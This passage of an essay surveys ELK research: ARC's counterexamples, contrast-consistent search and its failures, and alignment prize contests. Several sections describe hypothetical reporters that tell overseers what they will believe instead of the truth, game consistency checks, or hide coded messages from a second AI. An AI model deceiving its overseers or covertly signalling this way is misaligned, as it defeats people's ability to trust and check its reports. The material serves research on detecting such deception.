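The next proposal was based on where in the predictor's computation the reporter gets its information. The predictor computes the footage last, because no further computation is needed after that, so the report calls the footage "downstream" of everything else. The human simulator needs the finished footage, while the direct translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. So the builder lets *R* be the amount of computation the predictor must do before the reporter has what it needs. A further penalty on the reporter's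 own computation stops it from taking only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

Suppose that a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and that the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether a viewer will ever notice. The human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, now needs more computation than the direct translator, and a bigger predictor increases the extra computation.

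But a reporter that is penalized for every further step of the predictor's work does better by answering as soon as it can establish the answer. Let *D* mean that the diamond is in the room, and *B* that a person watching the footage will believe it is. An honest reporter says "yes" once it can establish *D*, but the breaker describes one that says "yes" once it can establish "*D* or *B*". People's beliefs are correct in the training cases, so this reporter gets every answer right there. Any argument for *D* is also an argument for "*D* or *B*", so it never has to wait longer than the honest reporter, and sometimes it can stop earlier and get a smaller penalty.

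A robber might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and be skilful enough to leave no clue. The robber will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it may not yet have computed whether the robber will take the diamond, but it is already certain that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. The reporter answers "yes", and the owner approves a plan that ends in theft. The builder had assumed that the predictor computes the facts before it computes people's beliefs about them, but when a thief tampers in advance, it can compute the beliefs first. This counterexample is useful for assessing any method that relies on reading a model's early computations, whether or not the model resembles a Bayes net.

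Christiano and colleagues also tried to exploit the fact that the direct translator works with only one particular predictor. If it detects the diamond by comparing the 38th variable with the 187th, it will produce gibberish when attached to a predictor whose variables mean something else. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and the builder could penalise it for that. The breaker answered with a human simulator that contains a description of its own predictor and outputs nonsense when attached to any other. The description adds little to the simulator's length if the predictor can be described briefly. This might be true of a physics simulation, which has few laws even if it tracks a vast number of atoms.

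Christiano and colleagues' last proposal was to compare answers across situations. If two situations are almost identical but people can see the tampering in only one, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and the mismatch might expose the simulator. The breaker responded by describing a reporter that plays the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers will pass people's checks. The group suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also thought that cheating might take less computation than translating a complicated predictor. They considered this argument far from watertight, and they did not rule out a consistency check that would work.

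### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University built a method based on consistency, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), and ran it on real language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they wanted to find the knowledge stored in a model without using any labels, since human labels may be wrong or unavailable where they matter most.

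CCS takes yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of each, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". It feeds both to the model. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, will differ between the versions for at least two reasons. The versions end in different words, and only one is true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and likewise for the "No" versions. It then trains a probe, a simple function that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

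Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. The probe's final answer is "Yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set.

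Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for asking the models directly with a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. In a test closer to the purpose of ELK, they began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. With direct questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to find what a model knew even when its answers were wrong.

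This evidence was encouraging, but it could not show that the probe had found knowledge, because the experimenters, and presumably most people, could tell which answers in these datasets were correct. Burns and colleagues had a separate reason for expecting CCS to find the truth. Whatever a model represents as true has to be logically consistent, and they thought that hardly anything else it represents would be.

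### Banana, Shed and Alice

That reason turned out to be wrong about the loss they had written down. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two terms become

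[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The second line holds because, for every question, either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. If *h* records whether a question has an even number of letters, it meets CCS's objective as well as the truth does. So does "what a person would conclude from the footage", which means CCS can't exclude the human simulator.

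Real probes give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for them, using a slightly corrected version of the loss. From any probe, they could construct another with the same loss and any set of answers they chose. Wherever the original answer differed from the chosen one, they replaced each of the two probabilities, p, with 1 − p.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find one or that a probe as simple as CCS's could represent it. Even if the loss doesn't single out truth, training might still find it because of something else about language models, such as how prominently they represent truth. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what training finds.

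They used film reviews from IMDb and DeepMind's language model Chinchilla-70B. Each prompt contained a review followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS changed only the probe's starting values. On ordinary prompts the probes identified the sentiment well, as Burns and colleagues had found. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and a substantial number of the CCS probes told "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard unsupervised methods mostly did the same: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

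Both versions of a prompt ended in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. The probes had to combine the added word with the label, giving a high probability to "positive" when one word was added and to "negative" when the other was. The first theorem uses this same construction, and Chinchilla's activations evidently contained the combination in a form that a simple probe could read.

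The next experiment used an opinion as the distraction, which is more realistic than ending the text with "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment, and the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. With a version of another model, T5, that had extra training to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

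In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a passage, and Alice never stated an opinion about that passage. Instead, the prompt gave examples in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

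A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods failed to distinguish them from other prominent features. Farquhar and colleagues expected unsupervised methods after CCS to have the same problem. A stricter consistency check might rule out "Banana", but a powerful model will be able to simulate what many other people and groups believe, and a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

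### Harder tests for later methods

Researchers kept working on the approach. In 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, presented an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On common misconceptions, mathematics and judgments of helpfulness, the algorithm did about as well as training on human labels. A chat assistant trained with it from Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 base model outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision.

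In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy for such methods. In most of them, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages, then tested a range of unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions to see whether they would generalise to hard ones. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which are old and weak by the standards of late 2026.

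Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt said that some character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They hypothesized that the loss of accuracy depends on how much the model attends to the feature. They also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which differ in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Only some combinations of many PCA directions avoided this, and these did not help on a similar test with comments from news sites.

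Another dataset consisted of sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. In real monitoring almost all the examples would be safe, so Canavan and colleagues trained on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. No method exceeded 0.75 except the probe trained on easy labelled questions, which doesn't use the unbalanced set. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. In the mathematics task, though, CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on an even mixture, which surprised the researchers.

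The last dataset mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about equally confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, reports that one method classified every liberal answer as correct. Mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, and combining many probes, helped on some datasets but not reliably.

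Canavan and colleagues tested an algorithm that is related to Wen and colleagues' but takes less compute and tends to produce labels of similar accuracy. They did not test Wen and colleagues' algorithm or any method that fine-tunes the model. The results are therefore strong evidence about the older probes and weaker evidence about the best current methods.

They also explained why a stated failure case matters more here than in most of machine learning. People would use these methods where they have no correct labels, for example to catch an AI that breaks the law in ways nobody would notice. A bad method can then look fine until it "fails catastrophically". Since ordinary use won't reveal the fault before then, somebody has to anticipate it and build a substitute case in which the experimenter knows the answer but the method has no access to it.

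### Whether the critics needed ELK

The researchers who found the flaw in CCS knew the ELK problem. Farquhar and colleagues cited the ELK report when they explained why anyone would want to elicit a model's knowledge, and they thanked Christiano for comments or conversations. When they announced the paper online, they treated CCS as an attempt at an ELK-style problem. They recalled the report's warning that a bad reporter could simply try to look consistent, and added that a human simulator could be as consistent under negation as an honest reporter. Shah, a coauthor, had praised Christiano's use of counterexamples in 2021. Another coauthor, Vikrant Varma, had posted his own counterexamples in an online discussion of ELK, including one in which a robber exploits an alien notion of object permanence.

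ARC had listed consistency checks among its failed proposals two years before *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2024), but the team still had to run the experiments. In a talk about the paper, Varma said that they had been "initially pretty optimistic about this kind of approach" and found the counterexamples once they looked more closely. They had spent a lot of time trying to turn CCS into a detector of deception. Their optimism was reasonable, because ARC's argument was about the worst case and CCS might still have worked on the models that people had. The same argument would also have counted against every other method in the ELK report, so it was little help in choosing which to try.

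Other critics used ordinary tools to find faults in CCS. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, Scott Emmons had noticed that PCA, which ignores consistency, achieved 97–98% of CCS's performance in Burns and colleagues' own data. Fabien Roger constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. Some of these critics may well have had ELK in mind, but comparing a new method with a simpler one doesn't require ELK. The theorem also had a precedent in machine learning. In 2019 Locatello and others argued that unsupervised training can't be relied on to separate the underlying factors in data, because the data alone don't determine which separation is right. Farquhar and colleagues called their own result analogous.

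Even without ELK, people would probably have discovered that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. ELK seems to have contributed more to the choice of Alice as a distraction. Someone running a routine check might add random words to the prompts and be satisfied when an improved method ignored them. A reader of the ELK report would also look for a coherent set of answers that represents somebody's beliefs rather than the truth. The parallel isn't exact, since the human simulator arises when a reporter trains on human judgments, and CCS uses none. But it led Farquhar and colleagues to predict that adding more consistency requirements would not be enough, even in methods that nobody had yet invented.

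Their evidence for that prediction is weaker than their evidence about CCS. They pointed out that the probe in the film-review experiment might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than track the opinion itself. They also tried to find a case where CCS probes tracked the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of them still thought it 90–95% likely that their hypothesis about other entities' beliefs was correct, though they were less confident than before the experiment. Canavan and colleagues' result with the agreeable character fits the prediction, but a probe could produce it just by detecting which solution had an endorsement.

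Canavan and colleagues credited Farquhar and colleagues with showing that prominent features can mislead CCS, and did not cite the ELK report. By 2026, researchers could learn from an experimental paper to test whether a method was tracking some feature other than the truth, without having read the ELK report's SmartVault example.

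## The view that a stated problem draws in and organises researchers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder in its game by proposing training strategies for ELK, and entrants could win a prize without solving the problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. It offered $50,000 for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

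The ELK contest is the main evidence for the claim that a clearly stated problem brings people into a field and gets them working on the same thing. A newcomer could read several moves by each side in ELK and try to add one, but couldn't do much with a goal like "make advanced AI safe".

### The case for entering

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on ARC's board, argued that people should enter the contest. He wrote that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC was then about a year old and had two researchers. It feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

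But Karnofsky thought that people with no prospect of working at ARC should enter the contest too. Anyone who gives money to alignment research, or recruits for it, needs some opinion about how hard the problem is. He compared a close look at the theory to visiting a charity before recommending it. The field was so young that a beginner had little to read first. Entrants also only had to make one move, and they had worked examples to imitate.

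He added that people ask better questions when they are trying to solve something. While reviewing a draft of the ELK report, he had asked why some very simple solutions would not work. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that readers would see why, and they changed the text.

Karnofsky called ELK pretty vaguely defined and expected most entrants to spend more than half their time working out the rules, which makes it a weaker example of a well-posed problem. ARC also said that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion. Still, the problem statement was precise enough for ARC to tell an entrant which known counterexample defeated a proposal, and ARC offered to do this by email for rough outlines. It encouraged people to ask even "dumb" questions in public, and said that a major purpose of the contest was to help them understand the problem well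 enough to start contributing.

### What the entrants proposed

The first batch contained 30 proposals from 25 people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared $70,000, and Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Karnofsky also entered and would have won $15,000, but board members were not eligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the February deadline. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. In ARC's *ELK prize results*, the judges sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexample they failed on.

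Unlike the human simulator, the direct translator can tell apart two situations with identical footage. One line of thought was that the builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

A bad reporter can earn this reward by describing a situation that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. It picks the situation by using the predictor's state as a source of arbitrary numbers, so its answers vary a great deal but don't indicate what happened to the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

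Other entrants proposed to reward variation that is useful. They added a second AI that sees the reporter's answers and uses them for some other task, most often to guess the predictor's internal state. Let *z* be that state, *a* the reporter's answers, and *g*(*a*) the second AI's guess. A simple version of the new loss is

total loss = *L*(answers) + *λ* · ‖*g*(*a*) − *z*‖²

where *λ* sets how much the guess matters. The idea works best if the second AI has limited computing power. Random-looking answers may contain a lot of information about *z* in principle, but working back from them to *z* could be very hard, whereas honest answers should be easy to use.

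The breaker's reply was that the reporter could send the second AI hidden messages. It might say "the diamond is on the pedestal" to mean one thing about *z* and "the pedestal has the diamond on it" to mean another. It could also use questions that people cannot settle, since nobody would correct the answers. Suppose there are ten such yes-or-no questions, and for each of them the true answer is "yes" nine times out of ten. The information in one honest answer, in bits, is

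−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

so ten honest answers carry at most about 4.7 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth and treats the ten answers as a code can send 10 bits. The second AI would find it more useful than an honest reporter, and training would favour it. ARC thought that channels like these are essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that they defeated.

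Entrants could repair the proposal by closing the channels, either by stripping out differences in wording or by asking only questions with few possible answers. They could also require consistent answers, so that a reporter who says the thief left through the roof must also say the roof was open. Making up each answer separately would no longer work, and sending a hidden message might take far more computation.

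To get around the repair, a reporter has to choose a possible world that is self-consistent and fits the footage, and encode its message in that choice. If people ask about the far side of the moon, it can describe that in any way, because no other answer depends on it. The builder can ban irrelevant questions like this one. But when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault undetermined, including whether anyone has tampered. The reporter would then answer the question the owner cares about most in whatever way encoded its message.

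ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation, but it assumed that in some cases one could. Every prizewinning entry in this family therefore had a counterexample. The entries won prizes because they forced the breaker to make a substantial new assumption about the world, more pessimistic than the earlier ones. That is much less than progress towards a solution, but it leaves a fairly definite question about how hard such codes are to compute.

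### Convergence

ARC listed sixteen individuals or teams under this strategy. Several submissions to the contest contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their number and quality surprised the judges. But most of them explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and it admitted that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be".

Another strategy, under which only Marks was listed, was to require the reporter to be continuous. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting a fake screen in front of the camera twice as fast as before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer doesn't see it happen. Very little has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is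 gone" to "the diamond is there". A penalty on sudden switches might expose the human simulator.

It is hard to say when the world has changed only a little. If that means a small change in the predictor's state, the breaker can describe a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the direct translator's answers would change more abruptly than the human simulator's.

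The contest looks like an expensive way to get new research ideas, because ARC paid many people for variations on ideas it already had. It seems to have been rather successful as teaching, since dozens of strangers had learned to reason as ARC's own researchers did. However, entrants may have converged partly because ARC told them in the contest rules that better data would probably not be enough and that it was most interested in losses that depend on the model's structure. People who start from the same examples and hints may well arrive at the same ideas, including ones that don't lead to a solution.

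### Who came and who stayed

The participant who later reviewed the ELK report and recalled much confusion about its assumptions had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. This reviewer found most of the value in watching the builder and breaker at work. Having to explain why their own training strategy might produce the human simulator made the difficulty of alignment much clearer to them than a general description had.

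According to the review, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among alignment researchers in Berkeley in January and February 2022. They tried out strategies on each other over lunch and dinner, and some held weekend retreats about it. For many junior researchers, it was the first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK. She came, later moved there, and had a research residency at Anthropic by the time of the review. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

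The reviewer stayed in the field, and people who tried ELK and left had less reason to write a review. Engaging with a problem for a weekend is also much less than doing research on it. The reviewer thought the invitation had greatly sped up the friend's move but could not say whether she would have found another way in. Several efforts to recruit people into AI safety were expanding at the same time, and the recruits had few other concrete problems to work on, so almost any clearly stated problem might have attracted many people. That supports the general view about stated problems more than it supports ELK in particular.

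The same reviewer had some sympathy with the argument that ELK reduced independent thinking. If everyone is discussing ELK, fewer people are likely to be thinking about something else. Shared discussion can also spread misunderstandings, and some people were unsure whether ELK was supposed to be the whole alignment problem.

Another reviewer called the report a model of how to present concrete problems so that more people work on alignment, but stopped reading after a few pages because it took a lot of effort and already had plenty of attention. The reviewer thought newcomers would do better to start with Christiano's essay on his research methodology, which explains how he arrived at problems of this sort.

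The lists of winners offer some further evidence. Vikrant Varma shared a prize for a proposal in the "useful to another AI" family and later helped expose the flaw in CCS. Jacob Hilton won money in the first round, and by 2026 he was helping to organise ARC's next large contest. It is hard to tell whether the prize changed what either of them did. A commenter on an earlier alignment prize, which rewarded the best recent work on any topic, complained that it paid for research that people would have done anyway. This complaint applies less to ARC's prize, because few people would have written an ELK proposal without the contest. But some of the winners would presumably have spent those weeks on other alignment work.

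### Prizes for other alignment problems

AI Alignment Awards ran a similar contest on two problems, offering up to $100,000. The first was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, which *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes as an AI keeping its abilities in new circumstances but pursuing the wrong goal there. The second was how to make sure that people can shut down an advanced AI system.

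The organisers received 118 submissions, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* lists seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000. One winner, Thane Ruthenis, had already won a prize for ELK, so the two contests drew partly on the same people. In a discussion of the contest's design, the organisers agreed that precise, measurable criteria are better, all else being equal. They thought nobody had yet stated these two problems well enough for such criteria, so they relied on judges.

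ARC tried the opposite approach with two purely mathematical questions about filling gaps in a matrix. One of them can be pictured as a table of correlations with some entries missing. If *A* is perfectly correlated with *B*, *B* with *C*, and *C* with *D*, then *A* must be perfectly correlated with *D*, so a table that gives their correlation as −1 is impossible however the missing entries are filled in. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* asks whether an algorithm can detect such impossibility in roughly *n* × *m* steps for any *n* × *n* matrix of this general kind with *m* known entries. ARC offered $5,000 for solving either question, and for this one it would also accept a proof that the task is at least as hard as certain standard computations.

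The questions in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matrix completion contest were much better posed than ELK, and mathematicians could check an answer without knowing anything about alignment, but nobody produced a complete one. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, the contest ended with three $500 awards for partial progress, and ARC learned mainly that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution.

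### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC returned to contests with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a neural network and predicts the network's average output, and a computer can mark the results. ARC hopes that such methods will eventually show how an AI would behave in situations that testers might never think to try.

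The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* specifies a simple network. Its input is a list of *n* random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and replaces any negative results with zero. The weights are also random, so the network has not learned anything.

For the first layer the answer is exact and easy. If the weights leading into a neuron are *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, its weighted sum of the inputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* = √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²). After zero replaces the negative values, the average is

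*σ* / √(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

A program can calculate this without running the network. In the second layer, though, the inputs are no longer normally distributed, and some tend to rise and fall together. The formulas for later layers are therefore approximations, and their errors pass from layer to layer. The obvious alternative is sampling: running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. Sampling is reliable but improves slowly, because reducing its typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

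The grader compares each prediction with the average from an enormous number of runs, far more than any entrant can afford. As AIcrowd set out the scoring, an entry's score on one network is

score = (mean squared error) × max(*f*, *C*/*B*)

where *C* is the computation used, *B* the budget, and *f* a minimum that stops very cheap but inaccurate programs from winning. Lower scores are better, and a program that goes over the budget on a network has its prediction replaced by zeros.

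ARC changed the network between rounds:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Arithmetic operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a total prize fund of over $150,000, most of it for the best scores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the entry that it judged did most to improve its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour "mechanistic" methods, which work from a network's weights rather than from running the network. They also discourage reliance on finely tuned constants and indecipherable code.

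### What the new contest produced

ARC had strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. In the warm-up, the leading entries mostly extended a formula-based method from ARC and combined it with trained networks. ARC then made the networks four times deeper, and in Phase 1 the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers made the next networks wider and shallower so that formula-based methods would be more competitive. Entries are scored automatically, but ARC chooses the problem and will change it if the winning methods aren't the kind it wants to learn about.

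When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks that no entrant had seen. Submissions to Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and one participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The provisional leaderboard and the entrants' write-ups already show quite a lot about what such a contest produces.

In *Predicting a network without running*, one entrant, jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd out of 311 in Phase 1, reported that twenty participants had published their findings. Two teams independently thought of replacing random inputs with the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over a sphere, and more teams followed. Another entrant then proved that, by one theoretical measure of error, no other fixed set of that size could improve on it by more than about 0.023%, provided that no direction has a negative weight. The contest also produced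 a new open problem, because entrants found that multiplying one formula's answer by roughly 0.992 cuts its error to about a third, but nobody could derive the number.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, shows people organising themselves around the task. One entrant generated and shared two large datasets, which several others relied on. Teams tested one another's claims and corrected a sign error that had misled some of them. A later update to the survey describes an entry that combined one team's way of sorting neurons with a set of directions like the one above, and reached the best accuracy published by then.

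However, most of the knowledge stayed private. An entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions found 864 that scored better than their own, and almost none of those came with an explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* says that prizes for scores reward entrants for staying silent, while prizes for contributions reward them for publishing. Entries in the ELK contest were proposals, so nobody could win without explaining an idea to ARC, which published the main ideas and the reasons they failed.

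### Winning without helping

Entrants in a scored contest can exploit flaws in the scoring. ARC warned at the start that its program for counting operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the count in the computer's memory, and it made entrants responsible for not hacking it. In Phase 1, a participant found that the program undercounted one operation, which roughly doubled the budget. The participant used this flaw, then told everyone, reported it to the organisers and declared their own top-ten score invalid. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned any computation that the program could not detect.

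A subtler method is to fit the program to the fifty networks behind the public leaderboard. Those fifty were also unusually easy. When one participant drew 20,000 random sets from the full collection, only 0.19% were at least as easy. The organisers warned in the thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that teams who tuned their entries to the public networks should expect worse results on the private ones. No published technique could account for the top two scores on the leaderboard, and the organisers removed both without a public explanation.

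Fear of gaming was also one reason the contest used random networks, although ARC ultimately cares about trained ones. When some participants asked for trained networks, ARC replied that these would make a contest harder to design. Entrants who knew how the organisers had trained the networks could spend a lot of computing power in advance on fitting a program to predict the answers, and a method that analysed the weights would struggle to beat that program.

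The ELK contest's rule also had a weakness, although there was no counter to hack. A proposal qualified if none of the listed counterexamples defeated it, so an entrant could in principle win by adding complications until the old counterexamples no longer quite applied. ARC saw something close to this in proposals that let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read. They were defeated by a counterexample that had "identical structure" to an old one but was not technically the same, and the judges found it unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. Entrants could also try being vague, because a breaker can't find a flaw in something the builder hasn't specified, so ARC asked for enough detail to implement a proposal. The judges admitted that they had used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes.

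The two designs also differ in how much entrants had to learn. Entrants in the ELK game had to understand why the previous moves had failed before they could make their own, so preparing an entry was a sort of training in alignment theory. In 2026 an entrant could do well without knowing anything about alignment. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models and did not require them to understand the code that the models wrote. According to jamesrahenry, entrants disclosed in nearly every write-up in the final wave that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction, and one entrant who produced an 82-page report had never opened a code editor during the competition. Some entrants clearly learned a great deal, and jamesrahenry spent about as much time reading other people's work as on the entry. But a high score is much weaker evidence that somebody is suited to alignment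 theory than a good ELK proposal is.

In a footnote to the 2026 announcement, ARC described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". It did not say which description applied to which prize, but the first presumably fits the ELK contest, given its stated purpose, and the second fits the matrix questions. ELK was at the centre of ARC's research in 2022, but no program could have marked the entries. By 2026, ARC could measure progress on some of its core problems with a number that people or language models could improve a little at a time.

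## The view that unsolved problems should guide strategic bets

When capable people have tried to solve a problem and failed, others usually conclude that the problem is hard. A funder or research institute may then use that conclusion to decide what to do. If nobody knows how to train an honest reporter for a powerful predictor, perhaps more researchers should work on that, or perhaps governments should stop anyone from building such a predictor. The lack of a solution can seem to support either plan, so separate arguments are needed to show that the problem is hard and that its difficulty supports a particular plan.

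### From "nobody has solved it" to "it is hard"

A failed search is strong evidence that something isn't there only if the search would probably have found it if it were. Emptying every kitchen drawer without finding your keys is much stronger evidence that they are somewhere else than glancing round the room without seeing them.

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a solution is within reach, meaning that researchers would find it if they made enough attempts. Let *s* be the chance that one particular search finds a solution that is within reach. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that a solution is within reach:

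*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, start at *p* = 50%. If the search had a 20% chance of finding a reachable solution, its failure lowers the probability only to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. If the search had a 90% chance, its failure lowers the probability to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. The same numbers give the prospects of trying again, provided that later searches are independent of the first:

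| After one failed search | Weak search (*s* = 20%) | Strong search (*s* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a solution is within reach | 44% | 9% |
| Chance that one more such search finds it | 9% | 8% |
| Chance that ten more such searches find it | 40% | 9% |

Another year of similar work has about the same poor chance of success whether the earlier search was weak or strong, so a director who asks only about that chance can't tell the two cases apart. They call for opposite plans, because a much larger effort has a good chance of success after a weak search but very little after a strong one.

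The assumption that attempts are independent matters a lot. Most of the 197 entries in ARC's ELK contest explored approaches ARC had already considered, so they counted as far fewer than 197 independent attempts, and ARC's own team was tiny. Fewer people have worked on ELK, and for less time, than on famous problems in mathematics.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, openly infer that a problem is hard from the fact that it remains unsolved. Their best-known open question, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A standard test case is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, includes a note giving two reasons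 for thinking that SAT has no fast method. The first is that many people have looked for one, which is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". The second, which the note's author found more compelling, is that a fast method for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.

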